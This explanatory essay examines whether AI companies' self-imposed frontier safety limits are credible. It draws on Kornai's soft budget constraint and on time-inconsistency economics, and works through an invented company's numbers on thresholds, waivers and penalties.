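# Do self-imposed AI safety limits hold when everyone expects them to be relaxed?

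## What limits have AI companies set for themselves?

A frontier safety policy sets out which large-scale dangers an AI company tests its most capable models for, and what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time.) OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of these policies rely on thresholds, which are measured levels of computing power, ability or release at which the company promises to add protections or to stop.

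The companies set these limits themselves and can change or drop them at any time. Does a promise like that affect what a company does?

### Where the policies came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea for these policies in 2023. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Its main commitment was not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind dates the first version of *The Frontier Safety Framework* to 17 May 2024.

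Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined afterwards. The law firm Freshfields summarizes the main terms. Each company would publish a framework naming the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless something reduced it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company could choose its own thresholds, which were due before a follow-up summit in France in early 2025.

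According to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a frontier safety policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the other eight Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no such policy, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

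The twelve documents vary a good deal. METR identified nine common elements and counted how many policies have each. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when testing happens, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without this, a low score may understate what the model can do.

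### One commitment from threshold to response

AI companies usually set their limits as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The company commits that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will put certain safeguards in place and delay release or development until it has done so. Part of the appeal is that people can agree to this even if they disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive, because the safeguards are required only once a model is dangerous, and until then the company has to do little more than run some tests.

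OpenAI's commitment on biological weapons is a good one to follow through, because the company has written out most of the steps. (The version described here dates from April 2025. OpenAI was revising it by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021.

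Companies can't directly test whether a model would help someone produce and release a weapon, since the ideal experiment, as Karnofsky points out in the Carnegie Endowment primer, would have volunteers do exactly that. They use indirect tests instead. OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent, and include questions on topics such as how to fix a failed laboratory process. The company runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. For the automated tests, it sets a score in advance that suggests the model may be near the threshold. It can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts, and it treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

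The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. Even after a high score, the group weighs all the evidence before deciding that the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more testing.

If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have security controls of a stated standard around the weights, and it must have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets the model. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, or giving access only to people the company trusts. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes how the harm could still happen and how well the safeguards work against it. The advisory group then recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

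A model reaches "Critical", the level above High, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

This chain leaves a lot of room for judgment. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the people who decide what is sufficient work for the company that wants to release the model. How a company handles uncertainty therefore matters as much as where it sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. This is stricter than acting only when tests show that a model has crossed, at least when the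 tests are inconclusive, which they often are.

### Compute, capability and deployment

AI companies have set some limits based on what a model can do, such as help someone make biological weapons. They have also based limits on how much computing power goes into a model and who gets to use it.

A compute limit takes effect before anyone knows what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had to repeat its full set of tests when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model to go through them, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both in a training run would quadruple it and trigger the tests. A company can track this during training, but compute is only a proxy for danger, and Anthropic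 described measuring effective compute as an open research question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, instead schedules a report on risks every three to six months, with a separate analysis when the company releases a model that it judges significantly more capable.

Capability limits are the most common kind. Besides biological weapons, they mostly concern cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human involved. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached that level.

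Anthropic's test for AI research is met if either its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the work. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

A deployment limit requires different protections for the same model depending on who will use it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets limits of this kind. If a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company must reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before releasing it externally. It need not do so before using the model internally or developing it further, though it must still secure the weights. For a model that can automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal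 use, because such a model could do damage without ever reaching a customer. The company may release a model to a few trusted testers without the usual capability assessment if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

The stage at which a limit applies matters a lot, because a limit on general release alone does not restrict what a company builds or how it uses the result internally.

### Who decides

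Under most policies, the company itself sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and writes any changes to the policy.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the description of each danger that the thresholds are based on, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Leadership can reject the recommendation. Anthropic's own specialists draft its risk reports, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination". The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of the company's management.

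The companies give outsiders a limited role in overseeing these limits. Anthropic has committed to a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must also commission an outside review when it heavily redacts the public version of a risk report covering its most capable class of model. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy doesn't let them block a release. OpenAI will use outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and if good ones are available. An independent commentary on Google's latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. California's recent statute requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework but lets them define the thresholds.

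The companies' safety frameworks score poorly by the standards of older dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Several companies have since written fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These grades are for the texts, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated voluntary company commitments as the weakest design, while noting that they are the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems.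 The ratings are one analyst's, as Rost acknowledges, but the point about which mechanism is operating does not depend on them.

### Breach, waiver and revision

A company can fail to keep a limit in more than one way, and it helps to have a separate name for each. Suppose a company called Alder has promised not to release any model that scores above 60 on a test of biological weapons knowledge until outside experts have spent thirty days trying to get past the model's safeguards.

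A company commits a breach when it passes a threshold and doesn't respond as the policy in force requires. Alder's new model scores 64, and Alder releases it after giving the experts ten days.

A waiver is a decision to accept a breach of a requirement, or to lift the requirement when it is about to constrain the company. For example, Alder's board sees the 64, hears that a rival will launch next week, and agrees that this model may be released without the thirty days.

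A revision changes the text of a limit and can make it stricter, looser or only clearer. Alder might raise the score from 60 to 70, extend thirty days to sixty, or specify which edition of the test it means.

A company can waive a limit by revising it. Suppose Alder raises the threshold to 70 a week after seeing the 64. The model is then below the threshold when it is released, so Alder has broken no rule. Anyone counting only breaches would miss the waiver.

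Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy, and an entry from October 2024 records that the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy, issued the same day, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed and poorer testing, and that the delay had posed minimal risk. This may well be right, since the delay was short and the company disclosed it. But the log would look the same if the company had simply found the rule inconvenient, so an outsider cannot tell from the text alone why the rule was changed.

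Some policies also contain an escape clause, which states in advance when the company may set a limit aside. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must also say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. A company that uses such a clause as written weakens its safeguards without breaching its policy.

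For these reasons, a limit holds if it makes a company act differently than it would have without the limit, whether or not the company's record is clean. Alder could keep its promise to the letter without the promise changing anything it did, if none of its models ever scored 60, or if it would have paid for thirty days of attacks by experts anyway to avoid a scandal. The promise could also do some good before Alder broke it, for instance by leading Alder to hire a security team it would otherwise have put off hiring. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a limit, so the evidence will usually be indirect.

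Some of that evidence should appear well before any model reaches a threshold. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have the next level of safeguards ready in time. That is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, the limit was changing what the company did before any model had reached it. This effect depends on what people inside the company expect to happen when a model reaches the threshold, because a manager who expects the deadline to move has much less reason to hire for it.

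## What is a soft budget constraint, and why does expecting a rescue change behaviour?

Economists say an organisation has a soft budget constraint when it expects someone else to cover its losses and acts on that expectation. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in the 1970s to explain why hardly any state firms in socialist economies closed, even when they lost money year after year.

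### Why the state kept loss-making firms open

A budget constraint means that an organisation can't go on spending more than it has, earns or can borrow. In a market economy, a firm that keeps trying usually goes bankrupt. In Hungary, the state rescued such firms instead, perhaps with a subsidy, a lower tax bill or a new loan.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, summarise Kornai's account that firms paid little attention to profit because they realised the state would cover their losses. A manager then has little reason to save on steel or labour, or to take on the unpleasant work of reorganising a failing plant, but she has a reason to ask for more of everything, since someone else will pay if she overspends. Kornai thought this demand for materials and investment helped cause the shortages for which socialist economies were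 known. Managers also had good reason to spend a lot of their time on officials, who had more say than customers over whether a firm survived.

Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, argues that this behaviour develops only once people expect to be rescued. One rescue isn't enough to produce it. A firm helped after a freak flood, for example, may go on running itself as carefully as before.

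### Who rescues whom

Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, gave the idea a general definition. A constrained organisation, such as a factory, bank, hospital or town council, is supposed to cover its spending from its own income and reserves. A supporting organisation, often a government or a lender, is ready to pay some or all of a shortfall. The budget constraint is soft if the constrained organisation expects this support and acts differently beforehand because of it.

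Suppose two hospitals each overspend by 5 million, and the health ministry covers both deficits. The first had made every saving it could find and was preparing to close a ward. The second had put off its savings because the ministry had paid up in each of the last three years. Both were rescued, but only the second had a soft budget constraint, because it was counting on a rescue when it decided not to save. Softness is a matter of degree, since a hospital may think a rescue is likely without being sure of it.

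Kornai, Maskin and Roland find several motives for rescue. A lender may put in more money because this is its best chance of recovering what it has already lent. A government may worry about unemployment, unrest or the next election. It may also fear that one failure will drag down suppliers and banks, which is the thinking behind "too big to fail". Officials may want to hide a failure that would reflect badly on them, and some take bribes. Kornai himself emphasised paternalism, meaning that the state felt responsible for its firms much as a parent does for a child.

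A government can help a firm by paying it a subsidy or by reducing or postponing its taxes. A bank can make the firm a new loan or let an old one go unpaid. Governments can also help indirectly, for instance with a tariff that keeps out cheaper imports, so that customers cover the firm's losses through higher prices. Soft budget constraints are easy to miss, partly because nobody records a tariff as a rescue in their accounts.

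Market economies have soft budget constraints too. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, give the American government's bailout of the savings and loan industry as an example. But they think the problem is weaker where lending is less centralised, and Dewatripont and Maskin's model offers a reason why.

### How a lender ends up paying for a bad project

Most earlier explanations of the soft budget constraint were political. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a lender who cared only about profit could also end up rescuing failing borrowers, as the Hungarian state rescued failing firms.

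In their model, managers have projects but no money, and a lender has money but can't tell a good project from a bad one until it has lent. Suppose a good project costs 10 and soon returns 12. A bad project costs 10 to start and another 10 to finish, and then returns 13, or nothing if the lender abandons it halfway.

The lender collects whatever a project returns. The manager gets a benefit the lender can't take, such as a better reputation or the perks of running the project. Suppose this benefit is worth 2 to her if the project is finished. If the lender stops the project halfway, she has wasted her effort and loses 1.

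| What happens to the bad project | Lender | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| The manager never proposes it | 0 | 0 |
| The lender starts it, then stops | −10 | −1 |
| The lender starts it, then finishes | −7 | +2 |

It is easiest to work backwards from the point where the lender has spent the first 10 and discovered that the project is bad. That money is gone whatever the lender does next. Spending another 10 will bring in 13, a gain of 3, so the lender finishes the project. It will have spent 20 to get 13, a loss of 7, but stopping would have lost it 10.

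The manager can work this out in advance. She knows the project is bad, but she also knows the lender will fund it to completion once it has started, so she proposes it.

The lender would like to announce at the outset that it never pays twice. If the manager believed this, she would not propose her bad project, and the lender would avoid losing 7. But she has no reason to believe it, because carrying out the threat would cost the lender 3. She would also be 3 worse off, losing 1 instead of gaining 2. Writing the threat into a contract doesn't solve the problem, because once the project needs a second payment, both parties want to change the contract.

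Dewatripont and Maskin consider two ways the lender might avoid funding bad projects. It could threaten the manager with legal penalties for proposing one, but it may need her to finish the work, in which case this threat isn't very believable either. Or it could pay managers with bad projects to withdraw before it has spent anything, but the payment would attract people with hopeless projects, whom the lender would otherwise probably have caught in time.

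The lender may well still lend. If nine managers have good projects and one has a bad project, the lender makes 18 on the good ones and loses 7 on the bad one. That leaves 11, compared with 18 if the manager with the bad project had not sought a loan. If more than two in nine projects were bad, the lender would lose money overall and would do better not to lend at all, so the managers with good projects would get nothing.

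A government in the lender's place might find it even harder to stop. Suppose finishing cost 10 and returned only 9. A lender who cared only about profit would stop, but a government that also counted the manager's gain of 2 would see a total return of 11 and carry on. Maskin and Xu point out that the same is true of a government that cares about jobs. The political explanations are therefore quite compatible with the economic one.

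A lender who can't stop projects later also has to choose them more carefully at the start. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Qian and Xu in which this explains some of the socialist countries' trouble with innovation. Planners couldn't count on ending expensive failures, so they relied on committees and experts to pick projects in advance. This worked tolerably well in aerospace, where people understood the physics, but badly in computing, where the science was so new that nobody could judge a project without trying it.

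### How several lenders can make the threat believable

Now suppose that no lender has more than 10 to lend, so a lender that pays to start a bad project must find another to pay for finishing it. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that this matters because the return depends on how closely the original lender supervises the project, and having to share the return gives that lender less reason to supervise. Finishing still costs 10, but it may now return less than 13.

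Suppose the finished project will sell for either 20 or nothing, and supervision raises the chance that it sells for 20. A lender working alone supervises until that chance is 80%, which costs it 3. It receives 16 on average (80% of 20), or 13 after the cost of supervision, as before. Each additional percentage point in the chance of success is worth 0.2 to this lender.

A new lender will want to get its 10 back on average. If it thinks the chance of success is 80%, it will ask for 12.5 of the 20, because 80% of 12.5 is 10. This leaves 7.5 for the original lender, so raising the chance of success by one percentage point is now worth only 0.075 to it, and it supervises less. The new lender can't see how much the original lender has supervised, but it can work out that the amount will be lower. If it cuts its estimate to 60%, it will ask for 16.7, which leaves the original lender with 3.3 and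 even less reason to supervise.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's equations, the original lender's supervision can fall to zero, but a much smaller drop would be enough to prevent a rescue. If weaker supervision cuts the return from 13 to 9, nobody will pay 10 to finish the project.

The manager can work this out too, so she no longer proposes her bad project. The lenders' threat to stop is believable because stopping is now cheaper than continuing, not because they have become tougher.

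Splitting up the lending makes this difference only if finishing the project returns more than it costs with one lender and less than it costs with several. If finishing returned less than 10 even to a lender working alone, that lender would stop anyway. If it still returned 11 after the drop in supervision, the lenders would finish the project, and the only change would be that nobody was supervising it properly.

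Economists have since found other ways to get a similar result. Dewatripont and Maskin note that renegotiation becomes harder when more people have to agree to it. The lender may also have a better use for its money. Finishing the bad project gains 3, so if a new project would gain 4 and the lender can't afford both, it will abandon the bad one. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Berglöf and Roland that works this way, and suggest that it may explain why rich market economies, which have plenty of good new projects, suffer less from soft budget constraints. They also describe a model by Qian and Roland in which local governments compete for investment by building roads and other infrastructure, which raises the opportunity cost of bailing out failing firms.

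### Time inconsistency

The lender's trouble is an example of a more general problem called time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when announced, but the planner will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people believed the government when it said it would never build dams and levees there, they would live somewhere else. But they know that the government will protect the houses once they are there, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

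Kydland and Prescott also put this in mathematical form. Suppose that people make an early decision x₁ and a later decision x₂, that the government's later policy is π₂, and that S measures how well society does. A government that chooses its policy at the last moment takes x₁ as fixed, because people have already made that decision. A government that could bind itself from the start would take account of one more term:

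(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part outside the brackets measures how much people's early decision depends on the policy they expect later. The part inside measures how much that early decision matters to society, both directly and through its effect on what people do afterwards. In the flood plain example, x₁ is how many houses people build and π₂ is whether the government builds levees. Deciding policy at the last moment does no harm if either part is zero. The first part would be zero, for example, if people built the same number of houses whatever they expected. Otherwise, deciding late generally gives a worse result.

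Their best-known application is to inflation. Suppose unemployment is normally 5% and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expected. If people expect no inflation, a government can create 4% inflation and bring unemployment down to 3%. But people who understand the government's aims will expect the 4%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the country has 4% inflation as well.

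This can happen even when politicians are far-sighted. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government takes the whole future into account every time it decides, but it can't influence decisions that people already made because of what they expected, so better judgment at that point doesn't help. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that new economic rules passed by Congress should take effect only after two years.

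A rule of this kind can set different responses to different circumstances in advance. The St. Louis Fed's introduction to the subject, *Rules vs. Discretion*, distinguishes such rules from those that require the same action in all circumstances, such as never paying for flood relief.

Time inconsistency covers many situations in which nobody gets rescued, including Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents. Once an inventor has made something useful, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expected this, they would invent less. The government is tempted to take away a reward it promised. With a soft budget constraint, the temptation is instead to help the organisation that the threat was supposed to discipline.

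That organisation can also create the situation where helping it is the best choice, as the manager does when she gets the lender to spend the first 10. The organisation and its rescuer usually keep dealing with each other, so each rescue gives people more reason to expect another.

Dewatripont and Maskin's model also describes when the problem will be worse. Economists already knew that a planner who couldn't carry out a threat would get poor results. According to Maskin and Xu, earlier models had not explained why carrying out a threat should be harder in a centralised economy than in a decentralised one.

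A soft budget constraint also resembles moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A driver with good insurance, for example, may be a little careless about where she parks. But her insurer has charged her for a promise to pay, whereas the lender in the model has promised nothing and may have sincerely said that it would never pay twice.

### Objections to the theory

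Some rescues are a good idea, even under this theory. If a sound hospital has one terrible year, closing it would be foolish. In the example, the lender is right to finish the project once it has spent the first 10, because finishing gains 3. The damage comes from the manager expecting the rescue. Without that expectation, there would have been no bad project to finish and no loss of 7.

But refusing all rescues also does harm, and Dewatripont and Maskin's model shows how much it can do. Suppose a capable manager can choose between a quick project that returns 12 and a slower, much better one that costs 10 to start and another 10 to finish, then returns 30. Halfway through, lenders can't tell the slower project from a bad one. If they assume that every unfinished project is bad, they will refuse to pay for finishing any of them. Capable managers will expect this and choose the quick project.

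With nine capable managers and one who has only a bad project, the lenders then make 18 in total. A single large lender willing to finish everything would make 90 on the nine slow projects, leaving 70 even if it lost the full 20 on the bad one. So a hard budget constraint is sometimes the worse arrangement, depending on how many of the unfinished projects are bad and how valuable the others are. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may partly explain why British and American companies seemed more focused on the short term than German and Japanese ones, which relied more on large banks.

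Softness is also hard to observe, because it depends on what people expect. An organisation may count on a rescue it never needs, or get one after expecting to close, like the hospital that was about to shut a ward. Counting bailouts is therefore a poor way to measure softness. But Kornai, Maskin and Roland argue that organisations learn what to expect from what happens to others like them, and a long run of rescues in one industry is decent evidence that firms there expect more. What organisations do before they get into trouble is better evidence, and Maskin and Xu report that substantial empirical work supports the view that the underlying problem is one of commitment.

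Researchers agree less about what causes soft budget constraints. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* disputes Kornai's emphasis on paternalism and argues that other causes are stronger. The cause matters a great deal for the remedy but hardly affects the manager's decision, since she will propose her bad project whether she expects the lender to be greedy, kind or corrupt.

Maskin and Xu describe a model of public ownership by Li, in which a project goes ahead if either the lender or the manager wants to finish it. Suppose finishing returns only 9, so the lender would lose 1 by going on. The manager would lose 3 if the project stopped, and the lender would have to pay her at least that much to agree to stop. The lender therefore does better to finish and lose 1. The natural remedy here is to take away the manager's vote. Cutting the return from 13 to 9 by splitting up the lending would not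 have been enough.

Attempts to harden budget constraints can also backfire. Maskin and Xu describe Perotti's argument about governments that try to do this by restricting bank credit. Firms short of cash may start supplying one another on credit, including to customers who will probably never pay. If enough firms become insolvent together, the government can't let them all fail. Managers who expect this have reason to wait for the general bailout, even if they could have reformed their firms.

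How tough a government is about rescues can also affect what people report. In a model by Aghion, Bolton and Fries, also in Maskin and Xu's survey, if the government dismisses the manager of any bank that needs rescuing, managers will hide their losses by lending more to borrowers who can't repay. If it lets managers keep their jobs, they will exaggerate their losses to get a bigger rescue. Aghion, Bolton and Fries propose that the government buy banks' bad loans at prices that vary with the amount a bank offers to sell, so that healthy banks have no reason to overstate their losses.

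## When should a company's own safety limit be believed?

A safety limit requires an AI company's developers to have safeguards ready by the time a model reaches a threshold, much as a budget requires a factory's manager to cover her costs. Both have less reason to prepare if they expect to be excused for falling short.

### How well the comparison fits

In this case, Kornai's constrained organisation is the part of the company that builds the models and their safeguards. The leadership and the board are the supporting organisation, because they can waive the limit. Investors, customers and governments can't grant a waiver, but they can tolerate one or punish the company for it. A large customer might cancel its contract, for example, or a government might open an investigation. Whether developers expect the leadership to waive the limit therefore depends partly on how the leadership expects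 these groups to react.

One weakness of the comparison is that no money changes hands when a board waives a safety limit. A state that rescues a factory has to find the money, and in Dewatripont and Maskin's lending model, lenders' threat to stop funding a project became believable only when none of them had enough money to finish it alone. A board can grant any number of waivers without running out of anything, which should, if anything, make safety limits softer than budgets.

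An AI company is partly responsible for deciding whether to relax its own safety limit. By contrast, a hospital that overspends has to ask for money from a health ministry, which is a separate organisation and would rather not pay. The executives who can waive a safety limit usually helped to write it, and they want the launch about as much as the developers do, so they may be tempted to abandon their earlier commitment.

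Part of the harm from waiving a limit also falls on outsiders, who have no say in the decision. The lender in the earlier example lost 7 on a bad project itself, so it had good reason to make its threats believable. A company whose waivers mostly hurt other people has less reason to want a limit that is harder to waive.

### What happens when everyone expects a waiver

The model below is an original illustration, not one from the economics literature. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real company.

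Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, has promised thirty days of attacks by outside experts before it releases any model that scores above 60 on its biological weapons test. Suppose it adds that the safeguards must survive the attacks. It expects to have a model above 60 in a year's time, and it must decide now whether to spend 20 million dollars on a bigger safeguards team. (All the figures below are in millions of dollars.)

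The bigger team raises Alder's chance of being ready when the model reaches the threshold from 50% to 90%. If Alder is ready, it releases the model on time and pays nothing more.

If Alder isn't ready, it can stop until it is, which costs 100 in delayed sales, or go ahead anyway, which costs 25. The 25 includes a penalty of 10, mostly from customers who leave in protest, and 15 of harm that Alder bears itself, such as the cost of cleaning up after people misuse the model. Going ahead is 75 cheaper, so Alder goes ahead.

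Alder decides a year earlier whether to hire the team. If everyone at Alder were certain that the company would stop, the team would cut the chance of losing 100 by 40 percentage points. That is worth 40, twice what the team costs, so Alder would hire it. But if everyone expects Alder to go ahead, the same 40-point cut applies to a loss of only 25. That is worth 10, half what the team costs, so Alder doesn't hire it.

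| What people expect if Alder is unready | Average cost with the team | Average cost without it | Alder's choice | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will stop (hard limit) | 20 + 10% × 100 = 30 | 50% × 100 = 50 | Hire | 10% |
| It will go ahead (soft limit) | 20 + 10% × 25 = 22.5 | 50% × 25 = 12.5 | Don't hire | 50% |

The waiver may look reasonable when it comes, as finishing the bad project did to the lender. Alder's executives can truthfully say that stopping would cost four times as much as going ahead, and that the safeguards were harder to build than they had hoped. But a year earlier, Alder made this situation five times as likely because it expected the waiver.

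### How much belief is enough

People are rarely certain either way. Suppose the managers who decide on hiring think there is a probability q that Alder will enforce its limit. Being unready then costs 100q + 25(1 − q) on average, which comes to 25 + 75q. The team is worth hiring if

0.4 × (25 + 75q) > 20

and this is true when q is more than one third.

So Alder's staff don't have to be sure that the company will keep its promise. If they think the chance is 40%, they prepare as much as if it were 100%. But if their estimate falls to 30%, they don't prepare at all. A real company has many teams with different costs, so its preparation would probably decline more gradually.

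Economists have treated central banks' promises in a similar way. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, describe a bank that announces the best plan it can and then abandons it with a fixed probability known to the public. They use that probability to measure the bank's credibility, which ranges from full commitment to full discretion. At an AI company, managers may have a better idea of the probability than the public, because they have seen what happened to earlier deadlines.

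One reason q can be above zero, even though Alder does better by going ahead, is that nobody knows the penalty in advance. Alder would stop if it found that the penalty in lost customers, resignations and trouble with regulators would be more than 85, because the 15 of harm would bring the total above 100. If its managers think there is a 40% chance of a penalty that large, then q is 40%.

### How large the penalty has to be

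Suppose instead that everyone knows the penalty and expects Alder to take the cheaper option. A penalty above 35 would make Alder hire the team, because being unready would then cost more than 50, and 40% of that is more than 20. Making Alder stop would take a penalty above 85.

With a penalty between 35 and 85, Alder would break its promise if it were unready, but it prepares well enough to be unready only 10% of the time. A limit that everyone expects the company to waive can therefore do a lot of good if waiving it carries a large enough penalty. A penalty of 40 produces as much preparation as a penalty of 90, but only the larger one stops Alder from going ahead with weak safeguards in the 10% of cases where it is unready. This matters a great deal if the result could be a catastrophe.

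Research on government deficits offers some guidance for when large penalties aren't available. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) finds that, under certain conditions, the best rule is a simple limit with the largest feasible penalty for any violation. The best rule allows for violations during severe shocks only if penalties are weak and such shocks are rare. If the same reasoning applies to Alder, it would be a mistake to start with a mild penalty and save the severe one for a worse breach.

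The penalty also has to reach the people who make the decision. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, considers governments that promise to hold their exchange rate steady. He argues that losses shared by the whole of society can't by themselves get a policymaker to follow the best rule, and that the policymaker must also face a personal penalty, such as a pay cut. Likewise, a fine on Alder might do little if shareholders pay it and executives still get a bonus for launching on time.

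So far, we have counted only the costs to Alder. Suppose that going ahead unready also does an average of 135 of harm to outsiders. The total harm is then 150, more than the 100 Alder would lose by stopping, so Alder ought to stop. If outsiders suffered only 60, the total would be 75, and going ahead would be better for society once Alder was unready. Even then, Alder should have hired the team, because 40% of 75 is 30 and the team costs 20. A waiver can therefore be the right decision once a company is unready, even though society would have been better off if the company hadn't expected it.

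The ideal penalty would equal the harm to outsiders, since Alder would then count their losses as its own. But nobody can estimate that harm accurately in advance, especially when most of it comes from a small chance of disaster.

### What a fast rival changes

A three-month delay may cost Alder 100 if no other company is close behind. If a rival can launch a similar model within weeks, some customers will leave for good. Suppose this raises the cost of stopping to 200. The penalty needed to make Alder stop then rises from 85 to 185, so the limit becomes harder to believe, even though nobody at Alder cares any less about safety.

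The penalty needed to make Alder prepare is still 35, because it depends on the cost of going ahead. But a race may make preparation more expensive, since the same engineers could be working on the next model. If the team cost 30 instead of 20, the penalty would have to be above 60.

A fast rival has the opposite effect if someone outside Alder can force it to stop. Stopping would then cost 200, so Alder has more reason to be ready, and it hires the team (at the original price of 20) if the chance of enforcement is above one in seven. Competition therefore makes a company less likely to enforce its own limit, but gives it more reason to prepare for a limit that somebody else enforces.

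### The case for flexibility

A hard limit does well in this example partly because the threshold is in the right place. Companies often have to choose thresholds before anyone has built a model that scores near them, and they may choose badly. Alder might discover that its test mostly covers textbook facts, so that a model can score 64 without being much help to anyone, and stopping would cost 100 without preventing any harm.

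Suppose that going ahead unready does the full 150 of harm if the threshold is right, and none if it is misplaced. With a hard limit, the average loss is 30 in both cases: 20 for the team, plus a 10% chance of losing 100. With a soft limit, the average loss is 75 if the threshold is right, because Alder is unready half the time, and zero if it is misplaced. The soft limit is therefore better if the threshold is more than 60% likely to be misplaced. (This ignores the penalty, since customers who leave Alder mostly go to its rivals.) A 60% chance is a lot of doubt, but perhaps not too much for some early thresholds.

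*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the same trade-off for a person who is saving for the future. She knows she will be tempted to overspend, but she also expects to learn things that should affect how much she spends, such as whether she needs a new roof. She should lock her savings away if temptation is her only problem, and leave herself free to choose how much to save if she is never tempted. The paper shows that when she faces both problems, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under some conditions she needs no other restriction and can decide how much more to save.

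Their model shows when it is worth leaving her a choice. Let θ be how much she needs the money now. When she makes her plan, she wants to maximise

θU(c) + W(k)

where U(c) is the value of spending c now and W(k) is the value of having k later. When the time comes, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead. The number β is at most 1, and the lower it is, the more strongly the present tempts her.

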